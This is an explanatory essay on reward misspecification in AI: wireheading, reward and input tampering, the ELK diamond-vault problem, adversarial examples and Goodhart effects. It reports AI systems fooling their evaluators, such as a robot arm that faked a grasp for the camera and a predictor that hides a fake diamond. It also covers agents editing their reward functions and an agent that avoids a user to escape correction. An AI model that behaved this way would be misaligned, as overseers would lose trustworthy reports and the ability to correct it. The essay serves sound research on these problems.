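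The example shows why accurate observation can be more useful to an agent than a pleasant illusion. Hibbard did not prove this for a broad class of agents, and he noted that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an exact model no longer needs its sensors. The agent's model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

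A utility function over states can even reward delusion directly, because an agent's sensors are part of the world. If the function rewards states in which the reward signal reads 1, the agent can satisfy it by fixing the signal at 1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a function of this kind to show that state-based utility does not guarantee protection against self-deception. Hibbard objected that his own functions were different in spirit, which is fair, since he meant utility to depend on things like dogs and people. But then the protection comes from choosing the right feature of the state, and somebody has to find that feature in the agent's model.

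### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

The robot could corrupt its score by giving the classifier false frames or by editing the classifier's code so that it returns 1 for every frame. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses both and shows that they need different remedies. In the paper's notation, the reward at time t is R(s_t; θ_t), where θ_t denotes the reward function's settings at that time. An agent tampers with the **reward function** if it improperly influences θ, whether by editing the code or by interfering with the feedback that trains the function. It tampers with the function's **inputs** if it changes the relationship between observations and the relevant facts more than the designers intended.

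The poster is a case of input tampering even though the camera accurately records what is in front of it, because the poster changes the relation between the frame and the woman's happiness. A robot that turns its head also changes what the frame shows, but designers expect that. The definition of input tampering therefore depends on what the designers had in mind, and physical facts alone don't determine which changes count.

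Everitt and colleagues recommend that an agent judge all predicted futures with its current reward function, to stop it from editing that function. A robot planning at time k then maximises R(s_t; θ_k) instead of R(s_t; θ_t). Changing the classifier to return 1 for everything would gain the robot nothing, because the current classifier scores the future in which that change is made.

This remedy comes in two versions, which behave differently when engineers want to correct a mistake. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, the designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change its settings by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser changes them so that both objects are rewarded, then collects both. In the first version of the remedy, the agent judges the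 future by its current function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. In the second, the agent plans as though it will always follow its current function. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that treat human feedback as evidence about the intended reward function. Such an agent has no reason to falsify the feedback, since false evidence would mislead it. But the designers must specify how feedback relates to what people want, and if they specify this incorrectly, the agent may ignore a valid correction. It may also seek more information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

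None of this solves the problem of the poster, because today's classifier assigns a score of 0.99 to the predicted frame that shows it. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for false inputs. A reward function with access to the agent's whole history could give reward only while the agent follows a policy that does the task, but anyone who can specify that policy might as well program it directly. Hibbard's remedy, which is more practical, makes the reward depend on the agent's beliefs.

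| What the robot maximises | Does editing the classifier pay? | Does the poster pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever score arrives | Yes | Yes |
| Today's classifier on predicted frames | No | Yes |
| A fixed function of the robot's beliefs about the room | No | No, if the function reads the beliefs correctly |

These answers hold only under assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the robot might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The proposed remedies also don't address whether the reward function was a good one. A mannequin could score as high as a person without any tampering with the camera or the classifier's code.

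### The hand in front of the camera

In 2017 a simulated robot arm showed the same problem in practice. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a method for training agents without a hand-written reward. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A reward model learns from these choices, and the agent trains on the model's output. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour.

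OpenAI's robot arm was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't judge the distance between the hand and the object because the clips were flat. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

The people made the mistake here, so the training data already contained the wrong answer. Better learning would not have helped, because even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the false grasp. Giving the people a better view did help.

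A commenter on the Arbital page relays a similar story, second-hand, from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to bring about what it recognised. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where it looked slotted on camera, and the recogniser misclassified it as slotted. The commenter thought the researchers had fixed this by adding the robot's joint positions to the recogniser's input.

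Both repairs supplied the missing depth information, which may be enough for a task as simple as grasping. But they depended on people noticing the failure and knowing what to add, and a more capable agent could find a false success that its evaluators never notice.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could detect such a failure from the AI's internals. In their example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and a camera's recent frames, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches for actions whose forecast video gets a high score from the second model.

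Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond but put a fake in its place, or put a picture in front of the camera. The forecast video shows a diamond on its pedestal either way. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally to forecast the video correctly after the camera has stopped showing the room. Christiano and colleagues call getting an AI to report such facts the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

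Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible to add more cameras that monitor one another, but they do not want to rely on this. A sufficiently capable system might make all the cameras show misleading footage, and they would rather not have powerful AI systems searching for plans that fool people in the first place.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" instead considers training a reporter, an extra part of the network with access to the predictor's internal calculation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can provide the training answers in easy cases, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any camera tampering is obvious. Engineers would hope that the reporter also answers correctly when a strong AI makes plans that people can't follow.

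Two different reporters would pass this training. The **direct translator** finds the facts in the predictor's calculation and translates them into human terms. The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the forecast video and the actions, and gives that answer. When the weak AI crudely covers the camera, both reporters answer that the diamond may be gone. When the strong AI installs a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is still there.

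If the person's conclusion is correct in every training case, the labels can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Both have the same error, so the outcome depends on the inductive bias of the training method. If people make mistakes, the labels favour the simulator. Suppose they label 10,000 clips and get 100 wrong. The direct translator's answers differ from the labels on those 100 clips, while the human simulator's answers match every label, so training that reduces error pushes the network towards the simulator. Correcting the labels would make the errors equal again, but it wouldn't favour the translator.

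Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the most natural thing for the reporter to learn, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a single plausible counterexample. Their argument therefore does not show that ordinary training would produce a simulator. They also conclude that richer training data and training penalties meant to favour honest reporters are insufficient.

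### "Looks happy to humans"

The defender of Yudkowsky's position on LessWrong made a similar argument about Hibbard's classifier, saying that it would learn what looks happy to humans. The argument is stronger for a classifier that receives only frames than for the reporter in the vault, because the reporter has access to a model that contains the hidden fact. The classifier has no such model, so it cannot tell a happy woman from an unhappy one if both produce the same frame.

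Labelling errors widen the gap between happiness and its appearance. Suppose people label 90% of polite smiles as happy, although only half of the women who smile politely are happy. A network that minimises its error on these labels returns 0.9 for a polite smile. Returning 0.5 would increase its error on the training data. A robot that maximises the network's score can therefore do well by encouraging polite smiles.

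A happiness classifier may not contain a detailed model of its labellers. A small network may gain little from learning their individual mistakes, and where labels are accurate, the appearance of happiness mostly coincides with happiness. The defender worried about what happens as the learner gets better at reducing its error and the optimiser gets better at producing the appearance without the happiness. He imagined a result that would convince a rater who looked at it for 15 seconds, even if no raters were left in the universe.

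The Arbital page illustrates the difficulty with an example about strawberries. One person waves objects in front of an AI's webcam while another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. "Strawberries" and "events that make the button-presser press the button" both fit the training cases. An AI with the second goal might study the button-presser's psychology and find a way to get the button pressed without a strawberry. The page suggests forcing the learned concept to connect the object and the button without passing through the person, but leaves open how to do this.

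A commenter on the page would partly accept the button. He felt hopeless about relying on an AI to extend a concept to new cases as intended, but was more optimistic about defining the concept as whatever a good evaluation process would approve, given enough time. On this view, "looks happy to humans" is tolerable if the humans can look long and carefully enough. Another participant had warned earlier that an AI might learn how people classify objects and then present a strange one whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it belongs to the category. The commenter accepted that building a good enough evaluator would require solving several large research problems.

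### Reading the agent's own variables

The critic in the LessWrong discussion wanted the utility function to apply to predicted states of the world, which the AI could render as video or, more naturally, as text. Rendering video helps with the poster, because the robot could calculate how the woman's face would look from behind the poster, where there is no real camera. But a classifier would still be judging her appearance in an image. If the AI describes its predictions in text instead, the approach depends on whether the text translates what the AI has predicted or contains what a person would want to read.

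A classifier could avoid both by reading the agent's internal variables directly. In a neural network these may be thousands of unnamed numbers that nobody can label "happy" or "not happy" by looking at them. Engineers can instead record the numbers that accompany each frame and attach the label that people gave the frame. A classifier trained on these pairs has the information it needs to recognise a poster. But, like the reporter in the vault, it may not use that information, because the numbers also encode what the camera shows, and a rule that uses only this part would fit the labels equally well.

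The variables must also match the categories people think in. Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty **ontology identification**, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. In their example, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor instead has a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z). A translator can search the positions for the diamond and check which of the person's descriptions applies. Some AI alignment writers call a closely related difficulty the pointers problem, because the designers need something that points from the agent's goal to the right thing in its model.

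This would be harder for happiness than for the diamond. Given the coordinates of the vault, a diamond is either within them or not, but nobody has a comparable list of the physical states in which a woman is happy. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose questions with straightforward answers, and even for these they had no method that survived their own counterexamples.

Hibbard recognized that the goal must somehow be matched to the agent's learned model. In his paper, the designers must write "specifications", which may be descriptions, pictures or sounds, and an algorithm finds the matching structures in the model. For a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy", the algorithm would have to find both John Smith and his health. Hibbard assumed that such an algorithm would exist and did not describe one. In his small example, the specification is "the variable that the sensors don't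 show", and exactly one variable fits. He wrote that if nothing in a model fits, the agent fails or continues learning in the hope of finding a match.

The model may not represent the relevant fact at all. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some possible observation would reveal it. An observation could reveal the poster, because someone can take it down and see the woman. But the model would not represent a private sadness that never affects her face, her voice or anything else the robot records.

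A match can also fail later, since the variables change as the agent learns. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on the old order would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Engineers could stop the model from learning, but then the robot couldn't understand anything new. They could also retrain the classifier after every update, but they would need labels for the new variables each time, including labels for deceptions that people can't detect. If the robot foresees how an update would affect its future behaviour, it may also have a reason to keep its model from changing.

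The critic was right that utility should depend on predicted states and not on camera frames. His proposal deals with the poster, but only by assuming that someone can already read the predictions. Some researchers would go further and make a concept inside the agent's model its goal, which requires finding the concept first.

### Attempts to elicit what a model represents

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, where they worked, still aims to separate forecasts in which the diamond stays from those in which it only appears to stay. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models, as a way for people to supervise systems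 more capable than themselves.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the problem. In its example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Its developers have the same measurements but none of sunshine, so they can't check its answers about sunshine. A solution would be a training strategy that guarantees the AI reports its own best estimate, both for what the developers can observe and for what they can't.

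Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback can, under certain conditions, give an AI an incentive to answer honestly. But they prove that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The AI may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. An AI that does this is the human simulator in the vault example, so the theorem extends that worry to all training methods that use only feedback about behaviour.

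Under the theorem, training on behaviour might still produce honest systems most of the time, if the learning method happens to favour them. The theorem also does not rule out strategies that examine the AI's internal calculation as well as its answers. But it counts against the hope that more careful labelling would be enough on its own, since it already assumes perfect labels.

Even an honest reporter would tell the designers only what the AI believes, which may be false. Friedl and colleagues distinguish this honesty from truthfulness, which means reporting what is true. If the robot wrongly believes that the woman enjoys sitting alone behind the poster, an honest reporter will say that she is happy.

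## How optimisation finds a classifier's errors

Even if designers solved the problem of the poster, the classifier could still make a few mistakes. Engineers usually judge a classifier by its error rate on ordinary inputs, but a planner acts only on the plan that scores highest, and a classifier that is almost always right can be wrong about that plan.

### The best of N plans

Suppose the household robot invents N plans at random, scores the predicted outcome of each and carries out the one that scores highest. One plan in 10,000 is good, meaning that it would make the woman happy. One in 1,000,000 is an exploit, and every exploit outscores every good plan. The remaining plans achieve nothing and score low. The robot picks a good plan only if its sample contains at least one good plan and no exploit, so

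P(good) = (1 − q)^N − (1 − p − q)^N

where p is 1/10,000 and q is 1/1,000,000. The first term is the chance that the sample contains no exploit. The second removes the cases in which it contains no good plan either.

| Plans compared (N) | Robot picks a good plan | Robot picks an exploit | Robot finds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.004% |
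| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% | practically 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% | practically 0 |

The robot's chance of choosing a good plan peaks at about 95%, when it compares about 46,000 plans. Designers who raised the number of plans from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to 100,000 would see the robot improve each time, and might reasonably expect another tenfold increase to help.

The designers would be unlikely to find the exploits through ordinary testing. If exploits are the classifier's only mistakes, it judges 99.9999% of random plans correctly. A test on 10,000 random plans has a 1% chance of including an exploit, and the designers would have to label about 3 million plans for a 95% chance of seeing one. Better training might make exploits a hundred times rarer. The robot would then have a 90% chance of choosing a good plan at N = 10,000,000, but at a billion plans that chance would again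 be 0.005%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that exploits outscore good plans. If they tied and the robot chose among them at random, 99% of its choices in any large search would be good, because good plans are a hundred times as common. There is some reason to expect exploits to score higher, since a poster can show the classifier exactly what it responds to, while a real woman turns her head and sits in bad light. But a classifier could also give its highest scores to clear cases of happiness, and then more search would do no harm.

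### Inputs made to fool a classifier

An optimiser can search for exploits directly rather than finding them by chance. Engineers train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each of its internal settings would change its error. The same calculation, applied to an input image, gives the change in each pixel that would raise the classifier's score.

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that near a particular frame, the log-odds of "happy" depend on each number with a weight of 0.01, positive for some and negative for others. Random noise that shifts every number by 0.01 mostly cancels out and moves the log-odds by about 0.04. If every shift instead has the sign that raises the score, the log-odds rise by 15, enough to take the probability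 from below 1% to above 99.99%. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input like this, which looks ordinary to people but which the classifier gets badly wrong.

Zack Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network classified 10 million random points without a mistake and still had many such errors. The points lay on two spheres in a space of many dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere each point was on. Its concept boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and most of the ellipsoid's axes ended inside the small sphere or outside the large one. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. An optimiser can choose a point that lies along one bad axis, where nothing cancels the error.

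Poor fitting is only part of the explanation. Davis also reports an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who altered images so that a classifier would assign them to the wrong category, then trained a new network using the wrong categories as labels. In Davis's illustration, the training set might contain birds that the first classifier labelled as bicycles and bicycles that it labelled as birds. The new network did well on unaltered photographs, so the faint patterns must carry real information about the category in ordinary photographs, even though people don't notice them. A network that relies on them has learned a rule that fits its labels, much as the network in the tank story did with the weather.

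An optimiser can also start without a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took networks that performed well on two standard image collections and searched for images that would score as high as possible. They found images that people could not recognise but that the networks classified with 99.99% confidence, including white noise classified as a lion. Some of their searches followed the gradient, while others used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly make random changes and keep the ones that raise the score. The evolutionary searches need only the score, which any planner has.

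Researchers had used similar searches, called activation maximisation, to picture what a network had learned. They started with noise and adjusted it until a chosen category or internal unit responded strongly. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) says that attempts to turn a network's internal representation back into an image led to the discovery of adversarial examples. The images often met the mathematical target almost perfectly but looked like meaningless noise.

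### When the highest-scoring images look right

Later work showed that a different kind of training can make the high-scoring images recognisable. An **adversarially robust** classifier learns from the worst small change to each image as well as from the image itself. If L(x, y) is the network's error on image x with label y, training minimises

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

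where Δ is a set of changes that should not affect the label, usually all changes below a certain size. In each round, an optimiser looks for the change that does the most damage, and the network then learns to give the right answer anyway.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used such a network to make pictures. They started from a blurred random image with roughly the colours and layout of a category, then changed it to raise that category's score while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. This produced varied, recognisable images, whereas earlier work with ordinary classifiers had needed extra rules about what natural images look like. The classifier behind their most impressive pictures was right only 45% of the time on ordinary photographs, so a network's highest-scoring images can be good even when its accuracy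 is low.

One of Santurkar and colleagues' measurements also shows why a second classifier is a risky judge. Their images scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator, on a quality measure that depends on a classifier's confidence (259 to 233). They scored worse on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the first measure probably overrated them.

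The closest match between a classifier's errors and people's comes from an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues that Davis describes. They trained robust classifiers, then used an optimiser to search for changes of up to 30 units that would make the classifier label one animal as another. These changes were surprisingly small, since two typical photographs from the same collection differ by about 130 units. They also altered what people reported seeing when they looked at the images for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect.

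This result is more encouraging about classifiers than about the labels they learn from. If a classifier matches human judgement closely enough, an optimiser that attacks it will also find images that mislead people, at least at a brief glance.

#### Fort's defence and its test

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to make an image classifier robust without adversarial training. Their classifier takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its internal layers. When an optimiser altered a blank image to raise the classifier's score for "cat", the image acquired features of a cat. Many researchers would have taken this as a sign of robustness, since optimising an image against a robust classifier has the same effect.

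Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that a standard attack missed many of the defence's errors. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still gets right after an attacker changes each pixel value by up to 8/255. Under the standard attack, the defence's robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The defence's random noise and its way of combining judgements had made the gradient almost useless to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the noise and designed their attack against a simpler version of the classifier. When they applied the results to the original, its robust accuracy fell to 11%.

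Fort found that their first report also contained a mistake, a bug that allowed changes ten times as large as the rules permitted. They fixed the bug and still broke the defence, but both episodes show how hard it is to find out whether a classifier has exploitable errors, since a search may fail simply because it was done poorly.

Fort and Whitaker then showed that even ordinary classifiers can yield natural-looking images if the search is suitably restricted. They used CLIP, a network from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Optimising the pixels directly still produced adversarial noise, so they built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and optimised all the layers together while adding noise and shifting the image. After 100 steps this gave coherent pictures of a volcanic eruption in Iceland or of Cambridge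 on a winter night, although no part of the system had been trained to generate images.

Their explanation is that natural pictures and noise patterns both get high scores, and which of them a search finds depends on the search method. This supports the view that classifiers learn a good deal about what things look like. It also means that the classifier's score alone gives no reason to expect the volcano rather than the noise.

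Their method still needed a correction for another exploit. CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains the words of the description, so an optimiser can write the word "volcano" instead of drawing a volcano. Fort and Whitaker discouraged this by subtracting part of the image's score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", a remedy that worked because they had already seen the exploit and could name it.

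### From pixels to actions

An optimiser that edits pixels can set each of 150,528 numbers separately, while a robot can only move things about and let the camera record the result. Most noise patterns that fool a classifier might never appear through a real lens. But a robot can hang a poster, drug the woman or build mannequins. Robust training against small changes to labelled frames gives no guarantee about these, because they are larger changes.

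A planner also relies on a world model to predict the outcomes that the classifier scores. If the world model wrongly predicts that a loud noise will leave the woman laughing, the classifier may score the predicted laugh correctly and the plan will still fail. Heavy search therefore selects for errors in both the world model and the classifier, but experiments on images test only the classifier.

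The recognisable images are also limited as evidence because a flawless portrait, though a success for an image generator, is a failure for the household robot, as the poster is.

A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raised a related difficulty with adversarial training, which requires a description of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the attacked inputs. For images, researchers assume that everything within a small distance of a labelled photograph should get the same label. No comparable rule exists for situations in the world, and there is no obvious limit on what an attacker that can rearrange the world may do. Asking people to label the new situations would be slow, and Gaziv's experiment suggests that people may have adversarial examples too.

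The image results therefore support only fairly modest conclusions. The fooling images show that a classifier can perform excellently on ordinary inputs and still give high scores to absurd ones, though the robust classifiers show that this doesn't happen with every learned classifier and every search. Neither result gives the proportion of exploits among the plans that a capable robot could carry out, which is the number that mattered in the best-of-N example.

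### The "faciest" face

A dispute over Grace's comparison of human values with faces involved the same gap between ordinary and extreme inputs. She had observed that systems that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested asking such a system for the "faciest" possible thing.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion understood this request differently. One took it to mean the most probable face under a generator. StyleGAN, which generated the faces Grace had shown, turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and setting every number to zero, its most probable value, produces a normal face. Another participant took the request to mean the image that scores highest with a face classifier, which he expected to look at least as strange as the old pictures from activation maximisation.

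The critic who had defended classifiers as utility functions argued that the strange pictures were irrelevant, because modern generators do not maximise "faciness". A diffusion model, for example, gradually turns noise into an image typical of its training data, and a classifier can steer it towards a category along the way. The participant who had stressed robustness to heavy optimisation agreed about how generators work, but said that this was why the comparison failed. Being able to produce typical essays is little help to someone who wants a really good one. He needs to judge reliably how good the best candidates his search can find are. The most probable essay would not be good either, since it would probably be a single word.

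In symbols, a generator steered by an ideal classifier draws an image x with probability

p(x | face) ∝ p(x) × p(face | x)

whereas a maximiser picks the x with the largest p(face | x). Suppose a noise pattern scores 0.9999 and an ordinary portrait scores 0.9. The maximiser picks the noise. For the generator, the higher score makes the noise only 1.11 times as likely as it would otherwise be, and p(x), which measures how common such images are, is so much smaller for noise that the noise practically never appears. Both men were right about the system they had in mind. Their real disagreement was about which system an AGI would resemble, and the critic thought that an AGI could plan by steered sampling too.

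The classifier's quality still matters in steering. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produces better images when a robust classifier steers it than when an ordinary one does.

The critic also claimed that more optimisation gives better results "according to the objective", and that it produces worse outcomes only in fairly contrived scenarios. The other participant replied that he was talking about objectives that differ from what people want. The critic's claim is nearly true by definition if results are judged by the objective, since a better optimiser finds higher scores, but it is too strong if they are judged by what people want. The best-of-N example requires only that rare exploits outscore good plans, and researchers have found such exploits in image classifiers and in OpenAI's simulated robot arm without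 setting up contrived scenarios. How often they would occur among an AGI's plans is unknown, so the critic could still be right about some systems.

The critic accepted that a classifier might fail as an AI planned further ahead into unfamiliar situations, but compared this to improving an image generator while leaving its classifier unchanged. In his view, engineers could improve the two together. His opponent replied that even a large number of perfect labellers would not be enough, because an AI with a hard task might find it easier to build a façade that convinces them (a Potemkin village) than to do the task. The critic also asked why imperfect planning should lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones. One answer is that the AI selects the plans with the highest scores, so even if errors are as likely to lower a plan's score as to raise it, the plans it selects tend to be those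 with scores that are too high.

His opponent also made a testable prediction. If engineers trained a diffusion model on all kinds of images except those with faces, then steered it with a face classifier, he expected them to have great trouble getting normal faces. He thought a sampler of typical plans would similarly fail to reach most good futures, because they would be too unlike the past.

Another participant defended Grace on narrower grounds. He thought the evidence supported her point about missing features, even if robust classifiers are very hard to build. He added that a good outcome may not require robustness against every possible optimiser.

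### Whether training can remove the squiggles

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats the prospects for robust training as a possible crux, and quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about them. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard training method, to leave "weird squiggles" in any function it learned, meaning inputs that look typical of the training distribution but that the function does not label as people intended. He did not expect that, by the time people were building AGI, anyone would have a competitive form of supervised learning free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

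Christiano's best guess was that correctly classifying all slightly altered natural images takes a bigger network and more data than correctly classifying most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a big enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis leaned towards Christiano's view, mainly because of Gaziv's experiment, but said he was not an expert. The evidence since then is mixed. Zhang and colleagues regard adversarial training as one of the few approaches that have survived serious attack, but Fort and Whitaker wrote in 2025 that no solution had yet emerged at scale. A commenter on the essay said that one very large vision network relies on shape, as people do, much more than smaller networks, which rely heavily on texture. He added that such networks still have adversarial examples, but that these look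 less weird.

Another commenter doubted that every useful category has a boundary smooth enough to learn robustly. A tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds, so profitable and unprofitable plans may be closely intermixed. Davis replied that a function from plans to profits still exists, and he blamed the learning methods for failing to capture it. They may both be partly right about happiness. A single word can decide whether a friend's remark pleases or hurts, but most mistakes like the poster one are far from any such boundary.

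Christiano's prediction concerns small changes to natural images. Even if it is correct, a classifier might still not judge mannequins or molecular smiley faces as people would wish.

### Goodhart effects

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Let V be the true value of a plan to the woman and U its score. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several ways optimising U can destroy its relationship to V.

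*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a high score is partly luck. *Goodhart Taxonomy* models the score as U = V + X, where X is error. If V and X are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)) < u for every u above 0

where E means the average and var the variance. With equal variances, a plan that scores 10 has an average true value of 5. The best-scoring plan disappoints, but a higher score still means a better plan on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because a designer who knows the variances can correct for them.

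*Extremal* Goodhart is more dangerous. Optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between U and V no longer holds, so a designer cannot estimate the correction from ordinary plans. In the best-of-N example, 99% of the plans that score at least as high as the worst good plan are good, but none of the plans that outscore every good plan are.

In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the sign of success without changing its cause. Smiles usually go with happiness, yet a robot that tells the woman to smile for a photograph does not thereby make her happy:

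P(happy | the robot makes her smile) < P(happy | she smiles)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers from a language model. These may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but padding an answer doesn't improve it.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent's goals differ from those of the people who chose the measure. A robot whose goal is the score fits this description if it studies the classifier to deceive it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* assumed that its language models were too weak for such strategies and warned that the trends it measured might not hold for stronger models.

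These effects often occur together. A robot might discover by causal tampering that posters raise the score, and then take the tampering to an extreme. The categories are still useful because each requires different evidence. Knowing the classifier's average error is enough to correct the regressional effect, but it gives no information about the others.

### Low training error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, turn this last point into a theorem. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned reward and D the distribution of situations and actions in the training data. The training error is

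error = average over D of |R̂ − R| / (range of R)

where the range is the highest true reward minus the lowest. The **regret** of a policy measures how far its true return falls short of the best possible one. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

Now take a bad policy with regret of at least L, and suppose that all the situations and actions it ever meets make up less than a share ε of the training data:

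regret(π) ≥ L and D(everything π meets) < ε

If the situations a bad policy meets make up less than a share ε of the data, some learned reward R̂ has an average error below ε and still makes that policy optimal. Let R̂ give the maximum reward in those situations and equal R everywhere else. The bad policy then gets the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it. The error is at most 1 in those situations and 0 elsewhere, so its average is below ε. For example, if a robot's poster routine accounts for 0.1% of the training data, a classifier with an error of 0.1% can still give the poster its highest score.

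The theorem establishes that such a reward function exists, and leaves open whether training would find it. A network with a sensible inductive bias might never learn to prefer posters. Fluri and colleagues also prove a reassuring result in the other direction. If the training data cover every situation and action, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. For a single choice between actions, the guarantee takes a simple form:

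regret ≤ error / (smallest share of the data that any action has)

An agent chooses a worse action than the best one only when its errors in valuing the two actions add up to at least the difference in their value, called the regret. If both actions are common in the data, a low average error means that neither error can be large. But if some action appears only once in a million examples, the designers need an average error below 0.0000001 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. If the agent can do things no one has yet done, some of its actions never appear in the data, and a low average error no longer guarantees a low regret.

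### Heavy-tailed errors

The harm from optimisation depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on their average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, the harm is weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that, among the top values of the measure, a higher score goes with a worse result.

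Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether designers can avoid this by keeping an agent close to a policy they already trust. Engineers commonly subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy P and the trusted policy Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

It is 0 when the two policies behave identically and grows as P does things that Q would rarely do.

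A distribution is **heavy-tailed** if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the trusted policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε, however small, there is a policy with

average score > M and KL < ε

If the true value is light-tailed and the error causes the score's heavy tail, the policy's average true value stays close to the trusted policy's even as the score rises without limit. This is called catastrophic Goodhart.

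A policy can raise its average score substantially while staying close to a trusted policy by getting an enormous score very rarely. Suppose the trusted policy scores above x with probability 1/x³. A new policy that scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves the same, raises the average score by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the trusted policy is only about 0.0003, because 1/x³ falls slowly as x grows. If the probability of a score above x were e^(−x), the same change would have a KL divergence of about 10.

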